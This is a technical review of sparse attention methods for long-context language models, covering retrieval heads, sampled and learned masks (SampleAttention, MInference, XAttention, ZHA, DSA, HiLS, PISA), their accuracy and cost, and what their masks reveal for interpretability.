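A fixed list of retrieval heads hides how the active heads change from one token to the next. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, recorded which heads of Llama 3.1 8B copied from the needle at each generated token. An average of 13 heads did so per token, but 238 of the model's 1,024 heads did so at least once. For each token, they ran the model once to find the active heads and a second time with those heads masked. Masking the active heads hurt retrieval far more than masking the same average number of heads from the fixed list or at random, and accuracy fell from 100 percent to zero as the number of masked heads rose to 20.

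Lin and colleagues also argue that the active heads don't simply rotate within a somewhat larger fixed pool. They measured the Jaccard similarity (the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in at least one) between the active heads and fixed lists of top heads. It averaged 0.35 for the top 20 and 0.12 for the top 100. But only 13 heads are active on average, so the similarity to a list of 100 can't average more than 0.13, even if the list includes every active head. An average of 0.12 therefore means that the list includes nearly all of them. For this model, a fixed list of 100 heads seems to cover almost all the copying, although it can't be used to predict which heads will be active at a given token.

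Text length also affects the list. *Can Retrieval Heads See Images?* (2026) finds different heads at 8,000 tokens than at 128,000 in Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that reads both text and images. When the researchers masked the heads found at 8,000 tokens and tested the model on texts of 100,000 to 131,000 tokens, accuracy fell to zero for images and to 9.1 percent for text. The heads found at 128,000 tokens were just as necessary for short texts. The model therefore needs both sets of heads at either length.

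Ma and Okazaki used retrieval heads to improve a model. Their method, RetMask, has the model answer ordinary user requests twice, once intact and once with its retrieval heads off, and then trains it to prefer the first answer. The masked model makes telling mistakes, such as shortening a company's name to the name of its city. As controls, they masked equally many other heads. On HELMET, a set of long-text tasks, the average scores at 128,000 tokens were:

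| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.40 | 44.73 |
| Against answers with other heads off | 47.19 | 45.48 |
| Against answers with retrieval heads off | 48.68 | 45.62 |

For Llama, masking other heads gives about a third of the gain, so most of it depends on choosing the retrieval heads. The largest relative improvements came in citing sources and ranking passages, which require looking things up in the text. For Qwen3, masking other heads gives over four fifths of the gain, and the remaining difference of 0.14 points was measured from single training runs. A second control for Qwen3, with heads drawn at random from the whole model, is inconclusive because the paper gives its average as 45.86 in one place and 45.37 in another, while the task scores it lists average 44.89. Ma and Okazaki suggest that Qwen3 gains less because it spreads retrieval over more heads,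 which can compensate for the masked ones.

### What a sparse mask adds to a list of heads

Finding retrieval heads doesn't require a sparse mask, because the retrieval score uses only the rows of generated tokens, and computing one such row takes time proportional to the length of the text. For the same reason, the score doesn't measure anything that happens before the model starts to answer. If a head in layer 12 moves the value from the needle to the question during prefill, and a later head reads it from there, the score doesn't count the first head's contribution. The score also counts only literal copying, so it leaves out heads that help the model answer in different words.

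A mask covers every block of the text and could reveal such intermediate steps. It also shows the passages at both ends of a link, whereas a list of heads shows only where in the model copying tends to happen. Rosser and colleagues cite the work on retrieval heads but don't check whether their red routes run through heads with high retrieval scores, which would be an easy first test.

The two methods would work better together. In the 1,000-token text, the last block keeps six links in each of 92 pruned heads, or 552 in all, and a researcher could cut each one in a separate run. In a text of 20,000 tokens with *k* = 25, the 16 global heads keep 400 links into the last block, and the researcher could use retrieval scores to test the most likely heads first. If cutting a link made the model fail to retrieve the number, that would show that retrieval needs the link. The researcher could then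 repeat the procedure from the block at the link's other end and work back towards the needle.

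## Estimating masks from a sample of queries

HiP and Stream run a separate search for every block of queries. If most queries in a head need the same keys, one mask estimated from a few of those queries can serve the whole head. Zhu, Duan and colleagues (2024) used this idea in *SampleAttention*, an early method for speeding up prefill without retraining. They had noticed that attention patterns in two open models, ChatGLM2-6B and InternLM2-7B, mostly consist of column stripes (keys that many later queries attend to) and a local window of recent tokens along the diagonal.

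### From sampled rows to whole columns

For each head, SampleAttention works as follows:

1. It picks evenly spaced queries, 5 percent of the total by default, and computes their exact attention weights over all earlier keys.
2. It adds up these weights by column, which gives one total per key.
3. It keeps the smallest set of keys whose totals make up a target share α of the whole, by default 95 percent.
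4. It adds a local window in which every query keeps its most recent keys, up to 8 percent of the text's length.
5. It computes attention for all queries over the kept columns and the window.

Only the columns depend on the text. Zhu and colleagues set the window's width beforehand, using 22 sample texts, so it is the same in every head.

Take four queries near the end of a text and six keys that all of them can attend to. The weights are invented, the target is 90 percent, and the example leaves out the local window:

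| | Key 1 | Key 2 | Key 3 | Key 4 | Key 5 | Key 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Query A (sampled)** | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| **Query B** | 0.45 | 0.03 | 0.45 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| **Query C (sampled)** | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| **Query D** | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.80 | 0.02 |
| **Total for A and C** | 1.10 | 0.03 | 0.72 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

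Keys 1 and 3 hold 1.82 of the total weight of 2, or 91 percent, so the mask keeps these two keys for all four queries. This works well for B, which retains 0.90 of its weight even though the method never read its row. But D retains only 0.15 because it depends on key 5, which no sampled query uses.

If the sample included all four queries, key 5 would have a total weight of 0.87 out of 4, and the mask would include it. In a longer text, even a full sample may leave out key 5. If 99 queries looked like C and one like D, keys 1 and 3 would still hold 91 percent of the total weight, and the method would stop after selecting those two keys.

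### The lowest retained mass

Zhu and colleagues measure a mask's coverage by its cumulative residual attention, or CRA, which is the lowest retained mass of any query. With $M_{ij}$ equal to 1 for the pairs that the mask keeps and 0 for the others,

$$\text{CRA}(M)=\min_i\sum_{j\le i}M_{ij}\,p_{ij}$$

In the example, CRA is 0.15 no matter how well the mask works for A, B and C. This makes CRA suitable for interpretability, where a researcher may care about a single query.

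The near-lossless theorem establishes that for any error ε there is a mask whose output differs from the dense output by at most ε. The proof uses a mask of all ones, which is dense attention. A second theorem extends the result to masks made of columns and a window with the same proof, so neither theorem shows that a sparse mask with a small error exists.

The useful result in the proof is that if no value vector is longer than *R*, a mask with a CRA of at least 1 − ε/*R* keeps every query's error within ε. The usual bound on the error is 2*R* times the dropped share of attention, but the factor here is *R* because the theorem doesn't rescale the kept weights. FlashAttention, which the paper's program adapts, does rescale them, so the 2*R* bound applies in practice.

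SampleAttention does not guarantee the CRA that this inequality requires. Zhu and colleagues define the problem as finding the fewest columns that retain at least α of every query's attention weight. Solving it would take too long even for the sampled queries alone, so they use column totals instead, which means the target applies to an average over the sample. If sampled queries retain 95 percent of their weight on average, up to one in ten may have lost half of it, and a query outside the sample may have lost nearly all of its weight.

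Their own test of the sampling is still fairly encouraging. On a text of 61,000 tokens, they built masks for three heads of ChatGLM2-6B, once from all queries and once from a 5 percent sample. The CRA, in percent, was:

| Columns kept | Layer 0, head 0: all / sample | Layer 13, head 0: all / sample | Layer 13, head 13: all / sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 17.9 / 17.7 | 80.6 / 74.9 | 98.6 / 98.3 |
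| 10% | 29.5 / 28.8 | 86.3 / 81.6 | 99.0 / 98.7 |
| 20% | 47.1 / 46.1 | 92.1 / 90.0 | 99.4 / 99.1 |
| 40% | 71.2 / 70.2 | 97.1 / 95.2 | 99.8 / 99.7 |

Sampling loses at most six points here and usually about one. But the test fixes the number of columns, so it doesn't measure the CRA the method reaches when it stops at its own target. The test also covers only 3 of the model's 896 heads.

*Stratified Sparse Attention* (2026) samples keys instead of queries and proves a bound on the error that holds with a chosen probability. It keeps the keys that rank highest on an estimate that takes little compute, then draws some of the others at random. The random part of the error shrinks with the square root of the number of draws. However, the bound also depends on how much attention weight falls outside the kept keys and how badly the estimate underrates an important key, and computing either exactly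 requires the dense scores.

On LongBench, ChatGLM2-6B had a total score of 833.0 with SampleAttention and 837.4 with dense attention, while InternLM2-7B scored 686.9 with SampleAttention and 685.5 with dense attention. Both models still decoded with dense attention. For ChatGLM2-6B, sampling 2 percent of queries instead of 5 lowered the score to 809.3, and lowering α to 80 percent gave 820.3. Halving the local window lowered the score most, to 792.9, so much of the accuracy depends on a part of the mask that the method doesn't estimate from the text. At 100,000 tokens, the local window is 8,000 tokens wide in every head's mask, compared with 128 for HiP.

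### A constant-factor saving

A text of *T* tokens has about *T*²/2 permitted pairs. If the method samples a share *r* of the queries, evenly spaced, it reads *rT* rows with an average of *T*/2 keys each:

$$rT\cdot\frac{T}{2}=r\cdot\frac{T^2}{2}$$

With *r* at 5 percent, this takes 250 million dot products at 100,000 tokens, compared with 5 billion for dense attention. At a million tokens it takes 25 billion, compared with 500 billion. The count is 20 times smaller at both lengths, so it still grows quadratically.

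The mask also grows quadratically, because its window is a fixed share *w* of the text. The window covers 2*w* − *w*² of the permitted pairs, or 15 percent when *w* is 8 percent. Even if the method keeps no columns, the window and the sampling, which computes scores but no outputs, require about 18 percent of the dense arithmetic. This limits the saving to about 5.6-fold. Zhu and colleagues measured attention 2.2 times faster than FlashAttention-2 at 96,000 tokens with α at 95 percent, and 5.1 times faster with α at 80 percent.

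With *k* = 512, HiP's search needs more dot products than a 5 percent sample of queries until the text reaches roughly 300,000 tokens. At practical lengths, the sample's smaller constant factor can outweigh HiP's slower growth.

### Sampling only the last queries

Sampling a fixed number of queries, instead of a fixed share, makes the search linear in context length. *MInference 1.0* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2024) does this for heads with a vertical-slash pattern, which is made of columns and diagonals. A diagonal links each query to the key a fixed distance before it. For example, an induction head produces one when a long passage occurs twice. MInference scores the last 64 queries against all keys, adds up the weights by column and by diagonal, and keeps a set number of the columns and diagonals with the largest totals. At 100,000 tokens, this takes about 6.4 million dot products, or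 0.13 percent of the number dense attention needs.

MInference also uses two other patterns, and chooses a pattern for each head beforehand by comparing the candidates with dense attention on a reference text. Some heads get a fixed mask of early and recent tokens, which needs no search. For others, MInference averages queries and keys over blocks of 64 tokens and compares every pair of averages. This search is still quadratic, but it computes only one score for every 4,096 token pairs. At a million tokens, it computes about 122 million scores, twice as many as the search for columns and diagonals.

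The last 64 queries may be a poor sample of the whole text. If D comes last in the worked example and is the only query sampled, the mask keeps keys 5 and 1 and drops key 3, which leaves B with less than half of its weight. Sampling the last queries makes more sense when a question ends the prompt and only the answer matters. Nawrot and colleagues found that 512 sampled queries worked best for two retrieval tasks and 256 for their other tasks. The two retrieval tasks also had the longest questions, averaging 338 and 458 tokens, so the sample seems to work best when it covers the question. The resulting mask shows which parts of the text the question attends to, and applies the same columns and diagonals to earlier queries that may have attended to other parts.

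MInference's accuracy relative to dense attention varies between models. On RULER at 128,000 tokens, Jiang and colleagues report that an extended Llama 3 8B scored 77.6 percent with MInference and 72.2 percent with dense attention, while Yi-9B scored 56.9 percent with MInference and 62.9 percent with dense attention. *XAttention* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) reports 54.1 percent for Llama 3.1 8B when MInference used the vertical-slash pattern in every head, compared with 76.9 percent for dense attention. *VSPrefill* (2026) keeps the columns and diagonals but trains a small indexer to predict them, without changing the model.

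### Sampling pairs in every block

XAttention samples pairs from every part of the attention pattern, because a link that matters early in the text may be absent from the final queries. It divides the pattern into tiles of *S* × *S* pairs and adds up the scores on each tile's antidiagonal, the line from lower left to upper right. It then applies softmax to these sums and keeps the smallest set of larger blocks that reaches a target share of the total weight. The search computes *S* of the *S*² pairs in each tile, or 1/*S* of the dense dot products. This is 12.5 percent for *S* = 8, and the search is still quadratic because *S* is constant.

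The antidiagonals cross every column in a block but not every diagonal, although Xu and colleagues say they cross both. In a 4 × 4 tile that starts on the main diagonal, the antidiagonal pairs query 4 with key 1, 3 with 2, 2 with 3 and 1 with 4, so the distance between query and key is always odd. The same holds for every tile when *S* is even, as it is in all their experiments. A diagonal one token wide at an even distance therefore contains no pair that the method reads. Wider diagonals always contain one, which may be why this does little harm in practice.

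An isolated link has a similar problem. With *S* = 8, the method has a one-in-eight chance of reading any given pair. If it reads the pair, it averages the pair's score with seven others before softmax. A scaled score of 8 among seven zeros averages 1, the same as eight scores of 1, although softmax would give the score of 8 over 100 times the combined weight of the eight 1s.

On RULER, XAttention with *S* = 8 still averaged 88.5 percent on Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 87.5 for dense attention. At 128,000 tokens, however, it scored 72.3, below dense attention's 76.9. Reading the same number of pairs at random instead of on antidiagonals lowered XAttention's average to 82.5.

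| Method | Pairs read to find the mask | Growth of the search |
|---|---|---|
| SampleAttention | 5% of rows | Quadratic |
| MInference, columns and diagonals | Last 64 rows | Near-linear, including the sorting |
| MInference, blocks | Averages of 64 × 64 pairs | Quadratic |
| XAttention | 1/*S* of the pairs in each tile | Quadratic |

### Accuracy across nine tasks

*The Sparse Frontier*, which Nawrot and colleagues released in April 2025 and revised in January 2026, is the broadest comparison of such masks. They tested six training-free methods, three for prefill and three for decode, on nine models: Qwen 2.5 with 7 to 72 billion parameters, Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion, and Gemma 3 with 4 to 27 billion. The texts were 16,000 to 64,000 tokens long, and 128,000 in some tests. Sparsity, the share of query-key pairs that a method leaves out, ranged from zero to 95 percent.

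| Kind of task | Tasks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One question about one document | SQuAD, QuALITY, TOEFL | Little loss at 95% sparsity |
| Several separate facts | Four values by key, 16 questions about a story | Substantial loss at 80–90% |
| Scattered facts, or most of the text | Tracking variables, finding the most frequent words, finding chapters without a purchase, finding the item acquired just before another | Loss at 50–67% for some methods |

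In prefill, masks made of columns and diagonals did best on retrieval, because they can select single tokens. Block masks did better on tasks such as tracking variables, where different parts of the text need different keys, because each query block can have its own set of keys.

The study did not test SampleAttention, but it did test FlexPrefill, which uses a similar target for retained mass to choose columns and diagonals. FlexPrefill did no better than choosing fixed numbers of them, and sometimes did worse. Nawrot and colleagues suspect that attention sinks use up most of the target. For blocks, Xu and colleagues found that a target worked better than a fixed number. On RULER, the target scored 88.5 percent and the fixed number scored 84.1 percent, with about a fifth of the pairs kept in both cases. Which rule works better may depend on whether a method selects blocks or columns and diagonals.

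On two retrieval tasks that Qwen models of all sizes solve almost perfectly with dense attention, 95 percent sparsity lowered accuracy (on a scale from 0 to 1) by 0.20 for the 72B model and 0.50 for the 7B model. On two hard tasks, the 72B model lost 0.21 and the 7B model lost 0.03. The 7B model had less accuracy to lose on the hard tasks, so its small drop there is weak evidence that its mask kept the right links.

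### How many keys longer texts need

Longer texts tolerate higher sparsity. When the methods kept a twentieth of the pairs, the average relative loss in the Nawrot study fell from about 33 percent at 16,000 tokens to 26 percent at 32,000 and 20 percent at 64,000. But a twentieth of a longer text is also more keys. To hold the loss near 20 percent, the methods needed these budgets:

| Length | Share of keys | Keys for the last query |
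|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 1/10 | About 1,600 |
| 32,000 | 1/15 | About 2,200 |
| 64,000 | 1/20 | About 3,300 |

The number of keys doubles when the length quadruples, so it grows roughly as the square root of *T*, and the size of the whole mask grows roughly as $T^{1.5}$.

In two other sets of measurements, the number of pairs needed also grew faster than linearly but slower than quadratically. With *S* = 8, XAttention kept 52 percent of pairs at 4,000 tokens and 6.9 percent at 128,000, so the number kept grew as about $T^{1.4}$. Zhu and colleagues measured from dense patterns that the share of pairs ChatGLM2-6B needs for a CRA of 95 percent in a needle task fell from 12 percent at 4,000 tokens to 4.2 percent at 128,000, which gives growth of about $T^{1.7}$. The three estimates come from different models and criteria, and each uses only a few lengths, so the exponents are rough, but none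 supports a fixed *k*. If *k* has to grow as the square root of the length, a tree search like HiP's takes about $T^{1.5}\log T$, which is sub-quadratic but well above near-linear.

### Studying a single query

SampleAttention's columns give each head one list of keys for the whole text. A key can enter that list because thousands of queries gave it a little weight or because a few gave it a lot, and the mask doesn't show which. In a needle task, a column at the needle would link every later token to it, so a researcher could not tell which tokens copied the fact or trace its route through intermediate tokens. MInference's columns and diagonals have the same drawback. XAttention gives each block of queries its own row in the mask, so it at least narrows a link to a block.

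A researcher can compute the exact attention row for any single query. SampleAttention already computes 5,000 such rows per head in a text of 100,000 tokens, then discards them after totaling the columns. Saving the 100 largest weights in each row, with their positions, would take about 3 megabytes per head. These weights would show which sampled queries used a given column, and would often include links that the finished mask leaves out. They would not cover the other 95,000 queries, so the sample should include the queries under study, such as the tokens of the question.

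## A learned tree index of keys

HiP's tree search takes near-linear time, but it represents each stretch of text by a single key and drops the whole stretch if that key scores badly. Zyphra Hierarchical Attention (ZHA) searches a similar tree but summarizes each stretch using all of its keys. Lufkin, Dawes and colleagues (2026) built the method at the AI company Zyphra to make existing language models faster on long texts, and they describe it in *Subquadratic Attention with a Hierarchical Tree-Structured Indexer*.

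### Summarising a chunk of keys

A chunk's share of a query's attention depends on its mass, the sum of the exponentials of its keys' scores. For a query *q* and a chunk of *C* keys, the logarithm of the mass is

$$F(q)=\log\sum_{j=1}^{C} e^{\,q\cdot k_j/\sqrt d}$$

Computing this exactly takes *C* dot products, as many as dense attention needs. But *F* is a convex function of *q*, so a tangent to it never rises above it and stays close to it near the point of contact. ZHA picks a reference query $\hat q$ as that point and stores the tangent there:

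$$t(q)=\frac{q\cdot\hat k}{\sqrt d}+\hat b,\qquad \hat k=\sum_j w_jk_j,\qquad \hat b=-\sum_j w_j\log w_j$$

The $w_j$ are the weights the reference query would give the keys if it attended only to this chunk. The summary key $\hat k$ is the weighted average of the keys. The bias $\hat b$ is the entropy of the weights, which is 0 if one key has all the weight and log *C* if all keys have equal weight. A single dot product with $\hat k$ then estimates the chunk's mass for any query.

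The estimate gets worse as the query moves away from the reference query. ZHA therefore uses several reference queries, 16 in the main experiments, and takes the highest of their tangents. No tangent rises above *F*, so a summary can underestimate a chunk's mass but never overestimate it.

ZHA builds the next level of the tree by summarising each group of *C* neighbouring summaries in the same way, so a node at level ℓ covers $C^\ell$ keys.

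### Descending the tree

The search scores every node at the top level against the query and keeps the smallest set that holds a share *p* of the estimated attention mass. It then scores only the children of those nodes, selects among them by the same rule, and repeats this down to the lowest chunks. Ordinary attention runs over the keys in the chunks that remain, plus the first token and the current unfinished chunk. Each query in each head has its own selection, whereas in HiP and Stream a block of queries shares one.

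For a small example, let each key be a single number, with *d* = 1, chunks of two keys and two levels. The eight keys are 0, 0, 3, −3, 1, 1, 1 and 0, the only reference query is 1, and *p* is 0.9. The example leaves out the tokens that ZHA always keeps. A query of 2 has scores of 0, 0, 6, −6, 2, 2, 2 and 0, and ZHA scores these nodes:

| Level | Keys covered | Summary key | Bias | Estimated mass | True mass |
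|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1–4 | 2.72 | 0.38 | 334 | 405 |
| 2 | 5–8 | 0.89 | 1.32 | 22.3 | 23.2 |
| 1 | 1–2 | 0 | 0.69 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 3–4 | 2.99 | 0.02 | 398 | 403 |

At the top level, keys 1–4 have 94 percent of the estimated mass, so ZHA drops keys 5–8 without reading them individually. One level down, keys 3–4 have over 99 percent. ZHA reads those two keys, which hold 94 percent of the query's dense attention weight.

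A query of −2 should put 99 percent of its weight on key 4, where its score is 6. But the reference query of 1 gives key 4 almost no weight, so the summary of keys 1–4 hardly reflects it. The estimated mass of keys 1–4 is 0.006, while their true mass is 405, so ZHA keeps keys 5–8 and drops key 4. With a second reference query at −1, the estimate for keys 1–4 rises to 334 and ZHA keeps key 4. The method therefore works only if its reference queries resemble the queries in real text.

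### Training and accuracy

The reference queries are the only trained part of ZHA. Lufkin and colleagues freeze the model and add up its dense attention weights within each chunk at every level of the tree. They then adjust the reference queries to bring ZHA's predicted shares close to these totals. For Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model with 35 billion parameters, training uses about a billion tokens of text and adds 81,920 parameters. It takes quadratic time because the target is dense attention, but the training sequences are only about 33,000 tokens long.

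They tested a deep tree (chunks of 4, six levels) and a wide one (chunks of 256, one level). With *p* = 0.95, both scored within noise of the dense model on mathematics, science questions and programming. On RULER at 256,000 tokens, the deep tree scored 93.3 percent and the dense model 96.0. A two-level tree with chunks of 4 scored 95.8 percent at *p* = 0.7 while reading 0.38 percent of the keys, or about 1,000 per query. HiP read 2,048 keys and fell from 77 percent to 21 at 128,000 tokens. The models differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the learned summaries lose fewer isolated facts.

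A mask can score well on a benchmark without keeping most of the attention weight. ZHA applies *p* at every level, so the target for a tree with *L* levels is only about $p^L$ of the weight. At *p* = 0.7, the target is 49 percent for the two-level tree, yet its RULER score hardly fell. With six levels, the target is 12 percent, and accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition, fell to 44.0 percent from the dense model's 93.1.

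ZHA did worse on Nemotron-3.5-Lightning-30B-A3B, which lacks the positional encoding that most models add to queries and keys to mark each token's position. With *p* = 0.95, reasoning and programming scores stayed close to the dense model's, but the RULER score fell by 10 percentage points with the wide tree and 25 with the deep tree.

The masks cover only the full-attention layers, which are 10 of the 40 layers in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and 6 of the 52 in Nemotron. A researcher tracing a fact through either model's ZHA masks would miss any step that takes place in the other layers.

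### The modelled speedups

The accuracy figures are measurements, but the speedups come from a roofline model, which estimates how long each step should take from its arithmetic, its memory traffic and the hardware's limits. Lufkin and colleagues did not release an optimised program for ZHA. For a light tree with one reference query, chunks of 8 and *p* = 0.75, the model predicts that ZHA decodes faster than dense attention from about 48,000 tokens, and faster than MiniMax Sparse Attention, whose indexer scores every key, from about 480,000. At a billion tokens, it predicts that ZHA is about 373 to 417 times as fast as dense attention and 52 to 58 times as fast as MiniMax's method.

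They checked the model against real running times only for dense attention. In decode, its typical error was 13 percent, but a tenth of the cases were off by more than 50 percent. An error of that size for ZHA could move either crossover a long way. The predicted gain is modest at 256,000 tokens, the longest texts in their accuracy tests. There, the light tree with two levels and *p* = 0.7 is predicted to decode 2.3 times as fast as dense attention, and it scores 92.7 percent on RULER.

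The forecasts for longer texts also depend on adding levels. In a tree of fixed depth, the number of top-level nodes grows in proportion to the text, and every query scores all of them, so the total work stays quadratic. Extra levels avoid this, but each one discards more of the mass. The billion-token forecast uses five levels at *p* = 0.75, so the target is to keep 24 percent of the mass. Raising *p* to $p^{1/L}$ would hold the target at *p* for any number of levels *L*, but Lufkin and colleagues point out that the rule would keep almost every node in the upper levels, and the cost would become quadratic again. They suggest that *p* should change with depth at a rate that suits the text, and leave the schedule to future work.

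### How many keys dense attention uses

To see whether a sparse search can work at all, Lufkin and colleagues also measured dense attention directly. They ran Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on six long works of fiction, up to about 256,000 tokens, and counted the keys in each query's exact top-p set. Averaged over heads, layers and books, the count grew as a power of the text's length *T*:

$$n_p(T)\approx c\,T^{\alpha},\qquad 0<\alpha<1$$

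The exponent α depends on *p* but stayed below 1 for every *p* tested. The idealised head with normally distributed scores would have an α of 1, so as texts get longer, attention in this model concentrates more than that idealisation predicts. In Nemotron, the count also grew more slowly than the text, but it fluctuated at long lengths and fitted a power law less well. The missing positional encoding may be the reason, but the two models differ in other ways too.

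A mask with a fixed *k*, such as Stream's, therefore retains a smaller share of the attention weight as the text grows. For that share to stay constant, *k* must grow as $T^\alpha$ and the whole mask as $T^{1+\alpha}$. Accuracy tests by Nawrot and colleagues implied similar growth, with an exponent of about 0.5.

The right *k* also depends on what the text contains. At about 64,000 tokens, Lufkin and colleagues compared how much of the text dense attention needs for 90 percent of its weight with how much a three-level ZHA tree kept at *p* = 0.9. The figures are medians over chunks of 16 keys:

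| Text | Chunks holding 90% of dense weight | Chunks ZHA kept | Dense weight in those chunks |
|---|---|---|---|
| RULER | 2.3% | 0.44% | 80% |
| Programming tasks | 11.7% | 5.0% | 78% |
| Fiction | 15.0% | 7.4% | 78% |

Covering the same share of the attention weight requires a *k* over six times larger for fiction than for RULER at the same length. A mask tuned on needle tasks would therefore miss much of what the heads attend to in a novel.

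Lufkin and colleagues took the top-p sets of many late queries in a text of 261,548 tokens and measured how much of the earlier text the sets covered together. As they added queries, the union of the sets grew to cover nearly all of it. A single list of important keys per head, like SampleAttention's columns, can't describe such a head well. But a key can enter a top-p set with a tiny weight, so this coverage doesn't show that nearly every token matters.

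### Indexers that score every key

Most models that select keys with a trained component do not use a tree. DeepSeek Sparse Attention, or DSA, which the Chinese company DeepSeek describes in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), adds a small indexer to each layer. For the token at position *t* and each earlier token *s*, the indexer computes a score

$$I_{t,s}=\sum_{j} w_{t,j}\,\max\!\left(0,\;q^I_{t,j}\cdot k^I_s\right)$$

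The sum runs over a few indexer heads. Each has its own query $q^I_{t,j}$ and weight $w_{t,j}$, but they all share one indexer key $k^I_s$ per token. The main attention then reads only the 2,048 highest-scoring tokens, and all heads in the layer share this selection.

The indexer takes little compute per pair because it uses few heads and low-precision arithmetic, but the number of pairs still grows quadratically. *IndexCache* (2026) points out that every layer repeats the full scoring, which becomes a large part of the attention compute in long texts. Lufkin and colleagues cite estimates that indexing takes 60 to 90 percent of the time in these layers when the text is near a million tokens.

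DeepSeek trained the indexer in two stages. In the first, which took 2.1 billion tokens, only the indexer was trained. It learned to imitate the layer's dense attention weights, summed over all heads and rescaled to total 1. At most 2,048 keys can each hold at least 1/2,048 of that total, so in a layer of 100 heads, an indexer that imitated the total perfectly would keep every key that has at least 5 percent of any one head's weight. In the second stage, the whole model trained for 944 billion tokens while reading only the selected keys. The indexer's target covered only those keys, so training did not correct the indexer when it wrongly dropped a key.

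HiLS-Attention scores chunks instead of single keys. Hu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Sparse Attention Done Right*, summarise each chunk of 64 tokens with the same kind of tangent as ZHA. A special token at the end of the chunk supplies its reference query. Each query selects the 32 chunks with the highest estimates and also reads a window of recent tokens. The weight of key *j* in a selected chunk *c* is

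$$w_{ij}=\frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{Z_{ic}}\times\frac{\hat Z_{ic}}{\hat Z_i}$$

Here $Z_{ic}$ is the chunk's true mass, $\hat Z_{ic}$ is the estimate, and $\hat Z_i$ is the total over the selected chunks and the window. The first factor divides a chunk's attention among its keys, and the second sets how much attention the chunk gets. The estimates thus affect the model's output, so ordinary language-model training improves them directly.

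Each query in HiLS scores every chunk summary, so the search grows as $T^2/64$, although HiLS is often grouped with the log-linear designs. Hu and colleagues suggest that an approximate nearest-neighbour search could bring it close to *T* log *T*, but they have not built one. The constant factor is small enough that HiLS still ran much faster than dense attention on long inputs. In a model with 345 million parameters, prefill at 512,000 tokens took 5.0 seconds, compared with 67.0 for dense attention, and each decoding step took 5.5 milliseconds, compared with 85.9. Dense attention was faster below about 16,000 tokens.

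### A log-linear search trained into the model

*Block Sparse Attention with Log-Linear Complexity* (Tang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) presents PISA, which does reach *T* log *T*. PISA averages the keys in blocks of 64, then averages neighbouring blocks in pairs to build a pyramid. Each query searches the pyramid from the top, as in HiP, keeping a fixed number of blocks at each level. Unlike HiP, PISA is in place while the models train from scratch, so they can learn keys that are easy to find.

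Their largest model has 2.67 billion parameters. Averaged over four kinds of needle task and five lengths from 1,000 to 16,000 tokens, PISA scored 62.8 percent and dense attention 66.2. However, PISA's budget of 32 blocks covers about 2,000 tokens, so at the two shortest lengths it leaves nothing out. At 16,000 tokens the gap is much wider:

| Task at 16,000 tokens | Dense | All block averages scored | PISA |
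|---|---|---|---|
| One needle | 98.8 | 59.7 | 71.3 |
| One needle among distractors | 23.1 | 7.1 | 10.0 |
| Several questions | 34.9 | 15.1 | 20.9 |
| Several values | 57.2 | 21.7 | 21.3 |

PISA mostly beats the method that scores the average of every block, so searching the pyramid instead of every block did not make retrieval worse. Both methods do much worse than dense attention, probably because averaging hides an isolated key, as it can in XAttention. Hu and colleagues found support for this explanation when they replaced the learned summaries in HiLS with averages. Accuracy at retrieving a single needle fell from 100 to 92 percent at 8,000 tokens and from 99 to 24 percent at 512,000.

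PISA's measured speed gain covers only block selection. Its selection was slower than scoring every block up to 16,000 tokens, but 2.9 times faster at 64,000 and 10 times faster at 256,000.

| Design | How it finds keys | Growth of the search | Keys per query | Model's own weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZHA | Learned summaries in a tree | Sub-quadratic if the tree deepens with the text | Varies | Unchanged |
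| DSA | A small score for every key | Quadratic | 2,048 | Retrained |
| HiLS | A learned summary of every chunk | Quadratic, with a small constant | 2,048 plus a window | Usually retrained |
| PISA | A tree of averages | *T* log *T* | About 2,000 | Trained from scratch |

### Estimated masks and native masks

The masks these methods produce can be evidence about either a dense model or a sparse one. When researchers use HiP, Stream or ZHA to study the original dense model, they get an estimated mask, which approximates where that model puts its attention. DSA, HiLS and PISA produce native masks, which are the selections a sparse model uses to produce its output.

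The dense model may have given a large weight to a key that is missing from an estimated mask, as the query of −2 showed. A key missing from a DSA mask, however, has a weight of exactly zero for that query in that layer. It also had no effect on which other keys were selected, because removing an unselected key from the candidates leaves the top 2,048 unchanged. The token's content can still reach the query through another token that copied it in an earlier layer.

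Presence in a native mask is much weaker evidence. DSA selects 2,048 tokens whether or not the heads need that many, and in a text of 2,000 tokens it selects everything. As with HiP's blocks, a researcher can compute the attention weights within the selection to see which heads used a selected token, and for a native mask these weights are exact. For HiLS, the calculation must include the second factor of the formula. If two selected chunks have equal true masses but estimates of 15 and 5, the model gives the first three times as much attention as the second, while an ordinary softmax over their keys would weight them equally.

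Logging a native mask is simple because the program already has the list of selected keys. At 128,000 tokens and four bytes per index, the list takes about 1 gigabyte per DSA layer, but only 8 kilobytes for a single query. The log has to come from the program that ran. *AttentionIndex* (2026) replaces DSA's full scoring with a faster search and measures the search's recall, the share of the original top *k* that it finds. If recall is below 100 percent, recomputing the full top *k* afterwards would list some tokens that the model never read. IndexCache reuses selections across layers, so a logged set may show which tokens a layer could read but not which ones it would have selected on its own.

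A native mask is exact only for the sparse model that uses it. DeepSeek made V3.2 from an earlier dense model and reports similar performance, but after 944 billion tokens of further training, the two may solve the same task in different ways. Hu and colleagues give a reason to expect differences. On a variable-tracking task over 8,000 tokens, their 345-million-parameter HiLS model scored 72 percent, while a model that selected chunks by their exact attention mass scored 23 percent and dense models scored 34 to 39. HiLS had probably learned to select different chunks, so its mask would poorly predict where the dense models attend.

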